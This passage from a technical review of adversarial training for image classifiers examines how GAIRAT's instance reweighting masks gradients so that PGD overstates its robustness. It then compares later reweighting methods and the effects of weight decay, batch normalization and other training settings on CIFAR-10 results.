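When the wrong classes' logits lie close together, the weights are nearly equal and the attack divides its effort among all the wrong classes.

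With four classes, for example, the logits might be 0.5 for the correct class and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the others. The class at 0.4 is only 0.1 below the correct class, but it gets just 40% of the weight, and the two classes at 0.1 share the other 60%. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the closest class's share to 91%. As the multiplier grows further, that share approaches 100%, and PGD moves in the same direction as it would on the CW loss.

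The difference can decide whether the attack succeeds. Suppose that raising one pixel by one level raises the nearest rival's logit by 0.02, lowers the other two wrong logits by 0.02 each, and leaves the correct one alone. The budget allows eight levels either way:

| Pixel moves by | Logits, correct class first | Prediction | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.50, 0.24, 0.26, 0.26 | Correct | 1.21 | 0.23 |
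| 0 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | Correct | 1.18 | 0.34 |
| +8 | 0.50, 0.56, −0.06, −0.06 | Wrong | 1.16 | 1.04 |

With unscaled logits, the cross-entropy is highest at −8, where the network still classifies the image correctly. PGD moves the pixel down from every starting point, away from the misclassification. With scaled logits, the loss is highest where the network misclassifies the image, and PGD moves the pixel up towards that point from the original image and most other starting points.

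The example is artificial, but it matches the pattern in the real results. GAIRAT's accuracy falls most under attacks that concentrate on the leading wrong class or attack wrong classes one at a time. On the Wide ResNet of Kanai and colleagues, changing the loss in a 100-step attack from cross-entropy to CW lowered GAIRAT's accuracy from 62.9% to 44.4%. The same change lowered the accuracy of standard training from 55.1% to 54.0%.

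### Restored gradients or a better direction

Hitaj and colleagues explain their attack's success differently, arguing that GAIRAT's reweighting weakens the gradients and that scaling the logits restores them. In the four-class example, scaling does make the gradient's common factor, (1 − p_y) times the scale, about four times larger.

PGD, however, uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient matters only if the computer rounds it to exactly zero. This normally happens when logits are too large. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) found this in defensive distillation, an earlier defence that made logits about 100 times larger at test time. The gradients became zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and one remedy was to divide the logits by the same factor. Croce and Hein also divided the logits, by up to 1,000, to make PGD work against a network with vanishing gradients.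 GAIRAT's logits are small and need multiplying, so rounding is an unlikely cause.

Yang and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's high PGD score to gradients close to zero, which they say leave the attacked images close to the originals. But small gradients do not shorten PGD's steps, so the attacked images need not be close to the originals in pixel values.

Kanai and colleagues found that GAIRAT had the smallest cross-entropy gradient of the methods they compared. One possible reason is that the factor 1 − p_y is near zero, but that requires a confident network, and GAIRAT's margins are too narrow for that on most images. Otherwise, the gradients of the separate logits must be small or largely cancel. Kanai and colleagues also found that the largest logit gradients were bigger than the cross-entropy gradient, which points to cancellation. When the terms nearly cancel, the sign of what remains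 depends heavily on the weights q_i, which scaling changes.

Direction is therefore the more likely explanation, but this is an inference from the form of the gradient and these measurements. A direct test would compare the sign of GAIRAT's gradient at each pixel before and after scaling. No one seems to have published such a test.

Research on other networks with low confidence supports it. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 robust models, not including GAIRAT. Two of them had logits near zero and never gave any class a probability above 0.51. For one of these two, rescaling the logits to a fixed range cut accuracy under APGD from 52.34% to 18.29%. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) found that the attack's gradient was small and also lacked a clear direction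 in networks trained at a high temperature, which is the number that divides the logits before the softmax.

A designer can produce the effect without special training. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) applies a very high or very low temperature to a finished model at test time. The model's predictions stay the same, but the attack can fail to find adversarial examples.

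The form of the gradient also suggests why scaling weakens the attack on standard networks. Their margins are already wide, so multiplying the logits by ten can turn a margin of 7 into 70. The computer then rounds p_y to 1, and the attack no longer pushes the correct class's logit down.

### Why more steps and restarts did not help

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues checked whether a longer attack would lower the scores. They ran PGD with 10 to 100 steps on one best and one last checkpoint for each method, and concluded that the attack had converged. Every run used a step size of 2.5% of the budget, so only those with at least 80 steps could move a pixel across its whole allowed range. Later results still support their conclusion. Hitaj and colleagues found that 200 steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, and a 100-step attack by Kanai and colleagues left it above 62%.

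Convergence means only that the attack has stopped raising its own loss. In the one-pixel example, PGD reaches the maximum of the cross-entropy and stays there, so more steps cannot bring it to the error. Restarts have the same limitation when most starting points lead somewhere other than an error. PGD+, which uses five starts, lowered GAIRAT's scores by two to three points, perhaps because some starts led to errors that a single run missed, but it did not reveal most of the problem. Croce and Hein had already warned against judging an attack's strength by its number of iterations.

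The choice of checkpoint probably added to the overestimate. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues saved the network at every epoch from 59 to 100 and kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy on the test images. If PGD-20 overestimates robustness more at some epochs than at others, this rule tends to pick an epoch where the overestimate is large. Their experiments with λ and the burn-in period carry a similar risk. More extreme weights and a shorter burn-in both raised PGD-20 accuracy, which they took as a gain in robustness, but more masking would also have raised it.

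Testing with a different loss would have exposed the problem with little extra work. Multiplying by ten is not reliable in general, because the best constant depends on the network. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) instead attacks the wrong classes one at a time, as BETA does. This was more reliable than PGD on either the cross-entropy or the CW loss. The paper also warns that rescaling can change which adversarial examples an attack finds, although it never changes the predicted class.

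### The reply in the final version

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues responded in the conclusion of their final version, conceding that GAIRAT, trained under PGD, defends well against PGD but not equally well against all existing attacks. They argue that no one can expect a defence trained on one attack to withstand every other attack, and propose training on more attacks as future work.

Training on one attack does not guarantee robustness to others, but that does not explain GAIRAT's failure. Standard training relies on the same PGD attack and also uses no CW examples, yet its accuracy falls by about one point when the test changes from PGD to CW, while GAIRAT's falls by more than 18. The mismatch between training and test is the same for both methods, so the difference must come from the example weights.

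The reply also treats PGD and CW as separate threats, but both search the same ball for the same kind of error and differ only in the loss that guides them. A claim of robustness at 8/255 covers every change within that budget, whichever algorithm finds it. If another attack finds more errors within the budget, the earlier estimate of robustness to the original threat was too high.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues published one network trained on more than one attack, called GAIR-RST. The 59.64% AutoAttack score on the code page for *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* belongs to this network, and RobustBench lists a model under the same title. GAIR-RST is a WRN-28-10 that was also trained on 500,000 extra images, so its score is weak evidence about plain GAIRAT, for which the code page gives no AutoAttack result. RST, the method it extends, is the fair comparison because it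 used the same extra images, and it scored 59.53%. The 0.11-point difference is negligible, and GAIR-RST was tested at a slightly smaller budget, 0.031 rather than 8/255.

GAIR-RST also uses the weights in another way. Its loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\Big[\,w\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{PGD}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{CW}}\Big]$$

where each KL term compares the predictions on the original image and on one made by the named attack. The two weights add up to one, so every image keeps the same total influence. An attackable image trains mostly against PGD and a guarded one mostly against CW. The network therefore never neglects its guarded images, as plain GAIRAT does, and its score is no evidence that giving those images less weight improves robustness.

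## Later reweighting methods and whether they hold up

GAIRAT's failure leaves open whether gentler or better-chosen weights could work. MART, a 2020 method from the team behind dynamic adversarial training, weighted images before GAIRAT did, but less drastically. For an image x and its attacked version x′, it minimizes

$$-\ln p_y(x') - \ln\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\big) + \beta\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)$$

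The first two terms of the MART loss raise the correct class's probability on the attacked image and lower that of the most likely wrong class. The third resembles the TRADES penalty, but MART reduces it when the network is confident about the unaltered image. Its weight is 0.05 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5. MART does not reweight the first two terms, so every image still contributes to training.

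PGD still overstates MART's robustness. Gowal and colleagues' very large MART network lost more than ten points of robust accuracy when they replaced PGD-20 with stronger attacks. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with MART had 54.03% robust accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 51.58% for standard adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, MART had 47.61%, slightly below the 47.92% for standard adversarial training.

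*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021; a different team from MART's) puts MART well ahead of standard adversarial training, with 48.40% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 44.90%. The two studies report nearly the same accuracy for MART but different accuracies for standard adversarial training. MART is more closely related to TRADES, and in both studies it is within a point of TRADES on a ResNet-18 and about two points behind it on a Wide ResNet.

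### A margin in place of a step count

Wang and colleagues blame GAIRAT's failure on its step count. With a ten-step attack, the count takes only a few values, and the highest covers both images far from the boundary and images that the attack nearly got the network to misclassify. The count also depends on the attack's path. In one example, 50-step PGD stalled after about 14 steps and never fooled the network, so the image was treated as perfectly safe, but a version with momentum and a line search fooled the network on the same image at the 15th step.

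Their method, MAIL, uses the margin between class probabilities on the attacked image:

$$m = p_y(x')-\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x'), \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(m-b)}}$$

Training then rescales the weights to average one in each batch. The constant γ sets how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows, and b sets the margin at which it falls.

On a ResNet-18, MAIL-AT, which applies these weights to standard training, raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 48.91% to 55.25%. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 44.22%, much better than GAIRAT's 33.35% but slightly below the baseline's 44.90%. Fakorede and colleagues report a larger shortfall of 3.7 points because their baseline was stronger. Their MAIL results match the original ones almost exactly, so they may have copied them instead of retraining.

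MAIL-TRADES, which weights only the KL penalty, improved AutoAttack accuracy over its baseline from 48.10% to 50.60% on the ResNet-18 and from 53.40% to 53.90% on a Wide ResNet. Clean accuracy fell by more than two points on both, so part of the gain may come from the usual tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. There was no gain on CIFAR-100.

A continuous margin seems to matter less than the argument against step counts implies. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of MAIL-TRADES with only two weights, 0.8 for images below a threshold margin and 0.2 for images above it. It reached 50.30%, close to the full formula's result. A version that gave some images zero weight reached only 43.40%.

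### Several attacks on each image

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* that GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images weights below 0.2. They also found that the set of 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD differed considerably from the set of 10,000 most vulnerable to a CW attack. Weights based on PGD could therefore be too low for images that the model would misclassify under a CW attack.

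However, GAIRAT's accuracy under CW fell just as much when it was trained with a CW attack. This is close to a direct test of the feedback-loop explanation for GAIRAT's failure, and it counts against that explanation. Training on CW attacks did not help MAIL-AT either. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 44.22% to 37.20%.

Locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT) attacks each image with both PGD and CW and trains on both results:

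$$w_1 L(x'_{\text{PGD}}) + w_2 L(x'_{\text{CW}}) + \max(0,\; C-w_1-w_2)\,L(x), \qquad w = 2\sqrt{1-v}$$

In the PGD version, v is the correct class's probability, and in the CW version it is the probability margin. The last term sets a minimum total weight of C = 0.1 so that training never skips an image.

LRAT gives vulnerable images more weight because w₁ + w₂ is larger for them, although Gao and colleagues say that it weights attacks within an image and does not weight images against one another. The square root keeps the weights moderate. The minimum rarely matters, because it applies only when the network gives the correct class a probability above about 99.9% on the attacked images.

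LRAT gained one to two points under PGD and CW on CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference under AutoAttack, where it scored 48.60% against 48.57% for standard adversarial training on a ResNet-18, and 46.13% against 46.21% on a Wide ResNet. A TRADES version gained at most 0.1 points. Running two attacks per image roughly doubles the attack computation, so on these results LRAT is not worth using.

### Learned and derived weights

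Other researchers have tried to avoid choosing a weight formula by hand. In BiLAW, from Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, a small neural network sets each image's weight. Its input is the list of margins between the correct class and every other class, because the nearest rival is often not the class that an attack reaches. Each update has three steps:

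1. Make a trial update of the classifier with the current weights.
2. Attack held-out images, measure the updated classifier's loss on them, and adjust the weighting network to lower it.
3. Return to the classifier's earlier state and make the real update with the new weights.

This is bilevel optimization, in which one optimization problem is nested inside another. A training image gains weight if its gradient points in a similar direction to the average gradient on the held-out images.

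On a Wide ResNet, BiLAW raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.0% to 51.4% over standard training, and from 52.1% to 53.6% when combined with TRADES. Clean accuracy also rose, by 1.5 and 4.0 points respectively. These are the best results for any weighting method here, but Holtz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 images, too few to establish a gain of 1.5 points. They also describe early stopping only for their own method. If the baselines were trained to the last epoch, robust overfitting could explain much of the difference.

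Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, derive their weights from a worst case. Standard adversarial training had about 49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 overall but only 14% on the weakest class, and they wanted to protect such images. Their method chooses the weights that make the total loss as high as possible, minus a penalty of strength r for departing from equal weights. The solution is

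$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/r}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/r}}$$

With cross-entropy, the weight is proportional to p_y(x′)^(−1/r). At r = 1, an attacked image with a correct-class probability of 0.15 counts 5.3 times as much as one with 0.80, and at r = 0.5 it counts 28 times as much. (Probabilistic Adversarial Training uses a similar exponential with the opposite sign, but its weights are almost equal.) Sow and colleagues report a gain of 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 under PGD. MAIL-AT gained more than that under PGD and nothing under AutoAttack, so the 3.5-point gain is weak evidence of better robustness.

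### A minimum weight for safe images

Fakorede and colleagues suggest that GAIRAT and MAIL fail because they take too much weight from images that already resist the attack. Their own formula adds a minimum weight, b:

$$w = a\,e^{-\gamma p_y(x)}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big) + b$$

The exponential gives more weight to images the network is unsure about even without an attack, and the KL factor gives more weight to images whose predictions the attack changes most.

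VIR-AT, which applies these weights to standard training, only recovers the baseline. These are AutoAttack accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset and network | Standard | GAIRAT | MAIL-AT | VIR-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.92 | 32.89 | 44.22 | 48.21 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.90 | 42.29 | 47.10 | 51.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.75 | 17.57 | 22.44 | 24.73 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.94 | 37.27 | 41.18 | 45.91 |
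| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 18.06 | 12.92 | 17.61 | 18.42 |

VIR-AT leads standard training by three to seven points under PGD on the same networks. Raising the minimum weight, b, removes much of that lead. With b at 0, 0.007 and 0.1, accuracy was 57.20%, 56.42% and 53.52% under PGD-100, and 47.32%, 48.21% and 48.17% under AutoAttack.

VIR-TRADES applies the weights to the TRADES penalty and beats TRADES under AutoAttack on every dataset, by 1.4 to 4.4 points. It also gained 1.3 points when both methods trained on 20 million synthetic images. But the weights strengthen the penalty for every image, because VIR-TRADES doesn't rescale them to average one. With b = 1.6, every weight is at least 1.6, so a penalty coefficient of 5 becomes an effective coefficient of at least 8, while the ResNet-18 baseline uses 4.

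A stronger penalty normally raises robustness by itself. When Fakorede and colleagues cut a from 8 to 1, which makes the weights nearly equal across images, the ResNet-18 still reached 50.08% robust accuracy. Plain TRADES reached 48.32% and full VIR-TRADES 51.03%, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. Running TRADES with a penalty coefficient of 8 or more would show how much of the gain comes from the weights.

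### Does the weight on safe images explain the results?

The table compares the formulas on two hypothetical images in a three-class problem. With the correct class listed first, an attack moves the safe image's probabilities from (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) to (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). It moves the vulnerable image's from (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) to (0.15, 0.75, 0.10), and the predicted label flips at the first step. For each method, the table gives the ratio of the vulnerable image's weight to the safe image's under the published settings, and the change in AutoAttack accuracy relative to the unweighted method for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For the TRADES versions, the ratio applies only to the penalty.

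| Method | Vulnerable weight ÷ safe weight | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT, λ = −1 | 160,000 | −15.0 |
| GAIRAT, λ = 3 | 56 | −10.3 |
| MAIL-AT | 72,000 | −0.7 or −3.7 |
| VIR-AT with b = 0 | 330 | −0.6 |
| VIR-AT | 3.3 | +0.3 |
| LRAT | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 3.6 | +2.5 |
| VIR-TRADES | 1.4 | +2.7 |

Every method with a ratio below four matches or beats its baseline, and every method with a larger ratio falls short. This supports the view that safe images need to keep substantial weight. But the ratio doesn't predict the size of the loss. GAIRAT with λ = 3 loses ten points at a ratio of 56, while MAIL-AT loses far less with much more extreme weights.

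GAIRAT's use of step count therefore seems harmful in itself. An image that barely survives the attack gets the same minimum weight as one that survives easily. MAIL-AT gives an image on the boundary about 660 times the weight of the safe image in the example. This would explain why MAIL-AT does less damage, though no experiment has varied the measure and the steepness of the weights separately.

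Moderate weights prevent a loss but don't guarantee a gain, since VIR-AT and LRAT only tie with standard training. The two methods with clear gains in the table both build on TRADES, and a stronger penalty may explain part of those gains.

### Weights from a teacher network

In adversarial distillation, a small student network learns to match a larger robust teacher's predictions on attacked images. Lee and Chung (2025) found in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* that a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student. A ResNet-18 student reached 44.07% AutoAttack accuracy with a teacher that had 73.71%, but 52.21% with a teacher that had 56.94%. The stronger teacher remained very confident on images altered to fool the student, and its student's robust overfitting was much worse.

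Their method, SAAD, weights each image by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the attacked version:

$$w_i = -\sum_k p^{T}_k(x'_i)\,\ln p^{T}_k(x'_i)$$

where p^T is the teacher's probability. Entropy is high when the teacher is uncertain and close to zero when it is confident, so SAAD can take nearly all the weight from some images. Unlike GAIRAT, it doesn't remove weight simply because the student has learned to resist the attack.

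SAAD reached 50.35% accuracy under AutoAttack with one teacher that transferred robustness poorly, compared with 44.76% for IGDM, the distillation method it extends. But SAAD also averages the student's weights over training. When Lee and Chung gave IGDM the same averaging, it reached 48.18%, which cut SAAD's lead from 5.6 points to 2.2, and its clean accuracy was 2.4 points higher than SAAD's. A SAAD variant that adds training on unaltered images matched IGDM's clean accuracy and led it by 1.5 points under AutoAttack. With a teacher that transferred robustness well, SAAD's lead was only 0.14 points.

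## Weight decay, batch normalization and other settings: the Bag of Tricks study

More than half of SAAD's original lead came from weight averaging, which is separate from its weighting of examples. In many published comparisons, the methods likewise differ in settings unrelated to the idea being tested. In the Bag of Tricks study, Pang and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10 training settings of 21 methods from their papers and code. The methods trained for 30 to 300 epochs, with batch sizes of 32 to 256 and initial learning rates of up to 0.3. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005.

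Unexplained differences between earlier results prompted the survey. Rice and colleagues had found that early stopping brought plain PGD training level with TRADES, but the TRADES code also stops early, one epoch after it cuts the learning rate. Rice and colleagues' PGD training also did much better than Mądry's even without early stopping, so something else had to differ.

Pang and colleagues took Rice and colleagues' settings as their default and mostly changed one at a time. The default is a batch size of 128, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Training lasts 110 epochs, and the learning rate drops at epochs 100 and 105. For each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, and they tested most of these checkpoints with AutoAttack. They probably chose checkpoints on the test set, since their plots track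 test accuracy, but they don't say so. Rice and colleagues found that choosing on the test set added only 0.2 points.

Most of the results come from single runs. The exception is a retrained TRADES network, whose AutoAttack accuracy varied by 0.10 to 0.24 points over five runs.

### Weight decay

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each update. With learning rate η, loss L and weight decay λ, the update is

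$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\nabla_w L + \lambda w)$$

At the default settings, the λ term shrinks each weight by 0.005% per update, or about 2% over the 391 updates in an epoch. With λ = 0.0001, it shrinks them by 0.4% per epoch. Smaller weights limit how closely the network can fit individual training images.

These are the results for plain PGD training, in per cent:

| Weight decay | Clean, WRN-34-10 | PGD-10, WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack, WRN-34-10 | AutoAttack, WRN-34-20 |
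|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 | 47.58 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 | 49.03 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 | 53.26 |

Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 adds 5.8 points of AutoAttack accuracy on the WRN-34-10 but hardly changes clean accuracy, so measuring clean accuracy alone would not reveal the effect. Doubling the network's width adds only about one point of AutoAttack accuracy.

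Networks with low weight decay learned faster at first but began to overfit earlier, before the learning rate was cut at epoch 100. Pang and colleagues therefore repeated the low-decay runs with learning rate cuts at epochs 40 and 45, just before overfitting set in. Clean accuracy matched that of the default network, but robust accuracy was still lower, so the timing of the cuts explains at most part of the difference.

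The study also compares two common set-ups. The TRADES code uses a weight decay of 0.0002, starts the attack from Gaussian noise and runs it with batch normalization in eval mode. Rice's code uses a weight decay of 0.0005, a uniform random start and train mode. Pang and colleagues report a gap of about five points in robust accuracy between them. Weight decay seems to cause most of the gap, since raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 with nothing else changed adds 4.5 points under PGD-10 and 3.5 under AutoAttack.

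Bag of Tricks then retrained TRADES with the higher weight decay. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 51.54% to 53.80% on the WRN-34-10 and from 50.59% to 54.39% on the WRN-34-20. The paper's stated gain of about four points applies only to the larger network. The 54.39% result returned TRADES, a 2019 method, to the top of the AutoAttack leaderboard for models trained without extra data, ahead of several newer methods.

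The gain over the original TRADES network is smaller. At a budget of 0.031, that network scored 53.08% and five retrained networks averaged 54.28%. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with its original weight decay, it reached only 51.85%. The rest of their set-up may therefore work poorly with low weight decay, which would exaggerate the benefit of raising it.

### Checks from other studies

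Gowal and colleagues varied weight decay on a WRN-28-10 and found a much flatter curve. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent under their strong suite of attacks:

| Weight decay | CIFAR-10 alone | With extra data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.74 | 53.58 |
| 0.00005 | 49.34 | 56.31 |
| 0.0001 | 50.72 | 57.40 |
| 0.0005 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| 0.001 | 50.44 | 58.41 |
| 0.005 | 47.61 | 55.10 |

In both studies, a weight decay of 0.0005 worked well and too little was harmful. The results differ for 0.0001, which was 5.8 points worse in one study and 0.1 points worse in the other. Random variation can't explain a difference that large, and neither can the timing of the first learning-rate cut, which came at epoch 100 in both studies. The networks and software differed, but no one seems to have traced the cause.

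The effect also varies within the Bag of Tricks study. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.5 points of accuracy under AutoAttack for plain PGD training, but only 1.1 and 1.4 points for two faster methods that trained for 15 and 24 epochs. Short training leaves less time for robust overfitting, so weight decay may have less of it to prevent.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, adjust the weight decay λ at every update in proportion to the size of the loss gradient divided by the size of the weights. On a WRN-28-10, this raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.19%, with the best fixed value they found, to 50.03%. Although they tried up to twice as many fixed values as adaptive ones, their baseline is more than five points below what Gowal and colleagues got from the same architecture with a fixed weight decay. Their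 adaptive result is also slightly below Gowal and colleagues' result.

One likely reason is the learning-rate schedule. Ghiasi and colleagues used a cosine schedule, and when Gowal and colleagues tried one, robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 47.49%. A baseline with one carefully tuned setting can still be weak if another is poor, so adaptive weight decay may mainly fix a problem that another schedule avoids.

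Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021) provide a third comparison in *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. Their DS-Net combines several kinds of network block and learns how much to rely on each. With PGD training and a weight decay of 0.0005, it reached 51.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.01% for a WRN-34-10 of similar size that they also trained. The Bag of Tricks WRN-34-10, which has an ordinary architecture, reached 52.19% with the same weight decay.

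That doesn't prove DS-Net is worse, because Du and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only an eighth of the test set, about 1,250 images, which gives a sampling error of roughly 1.4 points. But two versions of the same baseline differ by 2.2 points, which is more than the improvement Du and colleagues report. Using the right weight decay is therefore not enough to make results from different papers comparable.

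### Batch normalization during the attack

Batch normalization rescales each channel of a layer's output to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then applies a learned scale and shift. In train mode, it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so each image's prediction depends slightly on the other images in the batch. It also updates running averages of both. In eval mode, which is used for testing the finished network, it uses these running averages without updating them.

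The mode matters during training because every PGD step runs the network. In train mode, each of the ten steps also updates the running averages, using images that the attack has only partly altered. Suppose each pass replaces a tenth of the running average, a common default. One training update involves ten attack passes and one pass on the finished images, so the finished images supply

$$\frac{0.1}{1-0.9^{11}} \approx 15\%$$

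of the average, and the attack's intermediate images supply the other 85%. If the attack runs in eval mode, only the finished images contribute.

Pang and colleagues compared batch normalization's train and eval modes on six architectures, and they recommend eval mode. It changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.2 points and raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points. The gain in clean accuracy is credible because it appears on all six networks, and it is about as large as the gains claimed for some attack designs.

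### Batch size, optimizer, labels and activation

With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered the WRN-34-10's PGD-10 accuracy from 56.60% to 50.17%. When Pang and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion, to 0.4, accuracy recovered to 55.49%. Larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, and each update applies weight decay once. At an unchanged learning rate, a batch size of 512 shrinks the weights a quarter as much per epoch, much like lowering weight decay to 0.000125. That may explain why the 50.17% is so close to the 49.45% for a weight decay of 0.0001.

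Gowal and colleagues also raised the learning rate for their larger batches. A batch size of 512 gave 51.68% robust accuracy, 0.9 points more than a batch size of 128, but 1,024 gave no gain on CIFAR-10 alone.

The choice of optimizer seems to matter even more. On the WRN-34-10, SGD with momentum reached 52.19% under AutoAttack, while Adam and AdamW, which scale the step separately for each weight, reached 46.52% and 45.79%. But Pang and colleagues report only one initial learning rate for Adam and AdamW, 0.0001. AdamW shrinks the weights by the learning rate times the weight decay, so if they kept the default decay, each update shrank the weights a thousand times less than with SGD. The experiment therefore shows only that AdamW does poorly with these settings.

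Label smoothing moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Smoothing of 0.2 raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.8 on the WRN-34-10. Because smoothing can mask gradients, Pang and colleagues also attacked the ResNet-18 with 1,000 steps on the CW loss, and the gain fell to about 0.4 points. Gowal and colleagues found no consistent pattern. In their tests, smoothing of 0.1 lowered robust accuracy by 0.5 points and 0.2 raised it by about the same amount.

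The evidence on activation functions is similarly mixed. ReLU, the usual choice, sets negative values to zero, which gives it a sharp corner at zero. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU. It added 1.4 points of AutoAttack accuracy to TRADES on a ResNet-18 but only 0.5 to PGD training on the WRN-34-10. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, Softplus lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while Swish, another smooth function, added 0.6.

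Small gains like these are not fully additive. On the WRN-34-10, Softplus alone reached 52.70% and a smoothing of 0.1 alone reached 52.74%, but the two together reached only 53.01%.

### How these effects compare with attack design

The table sets some of these changes beside changes to the training attack. All the figures come from PGD training on CIFAR-10 alone and from strong test attacks:

| Change | Study | Effect on robust accuracy (points) |
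|---|---|---|
| Attack steps, 4 to 10 | Gowal and colleagues | +2.9 |
| Attack steps, 10 to 16 | Gowal and colleagues | +0.5 |
| Training budget, 8/255 to 9.6/255 | Gowal and colleagues | +1.0 |
| Attack loss, cross-entropy to margin | Gowal and colleagues | −2.0 |
| Learning-rate schedule, stepwise to cosine | Gowal and colleagues | −3.3 |
| Training length, 100 to 200 epochs | Gowal and colleagues | +0.9 |
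| Training length, 200 to 400 epochs | Gowal and colleagues | −0.6 |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.0005 | Gowal and colleagues | +0.1 |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.0005 | Pang and colleagues | +5.8 |
| Label smoothing, 0 to 0.2 | Pang and colleagues | +0.8 |

Once the attack has about ten steps and uses the cross-entropy loss, further changes to it change robust accuracy by about a point. The learning-rate schedule can change robust accuracy by three points, and weight decay by anything from almost nothing to nearly six. The best training length also depends on the data. Training for 400 epochs instead of 200 raised robust accuracy by a point with 500,000 extra images, but lowered it by 0.6 points without them.

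The effect of an attack setting can also depend on the rest of the method. For TRADES, Gowal and colleagues report in an appendix that training budgets of 8.8/255 and 9.6/255 raised robust accuracy by 0.9 and 0.6 points with CIFAR-10 alone, but lowered it by 0.2 and 0.8 points with the extra data.

A changed default can even make a harmful attack design look useful. When Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with attacks that stop soon after the label flips, one version reached 49.81% under AutoAttack. Suppose a team trained that network at a weight decay of 0.0005 and compared it with a baseline trained at 0.0002:

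| Training | Weight decay | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stopped attack | 0.0005 | 88.81 | 49.81 |
| Full attack, mismatched baseline | 0.0002 | 86.14 | 48.72 |
| Full attack, matched baseline | 0.0005 | 86.07 | 52.19 |

Compared with a baseline that uses a different weight decay, stopping early seems to add 1.1 points of robust accuracy and 2.7 points of clean accuracy. With equal weight decay, it loses 2.4 points of robust accuracy. Both weight-decay values were standard when the study appeared, so the first comparison would not have looked unusual.

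### Tuning both methods equally

A fair comparison requires tuning the new method and the baseline over the same settings and ranges, with the same number of trials. Copying the baseline's result from its original paper is unfair because the new method then benefits from improvements in training practice made since that paper.

*Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already found that robustness varies in complicated ways across training settings, and recommended automatic search. The largest such search is *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023), which tested 19,208 configurations on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10 in about 50,000 GPU hours. Most runs began with ordinary training and then switched to adversarial training. The main question was whether the two phases need different learning rates, momentum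 and batch sizes.

For individual configurations, separate settings cut the error on attacked images by up to 43% and the error on clean images by up to 80%. When Mendes and colleagues compared the best separate settings with the best shared ones, the average reductions were 5% on attacked images and 9% on clean ones. A 5% reduction would take an error rate of 50% down to 47.5%. The configurations that gained most used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase.

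Some of that average gain may come from searching more combinations. Separate settings allow 2,560 combinations, including all 320 that shared settings allow. The best result from the larger set therefore can't be worse, and it has more chances to benefit from a lucky run. A new method with two extra settings to tune has the same advantage over its baseline.

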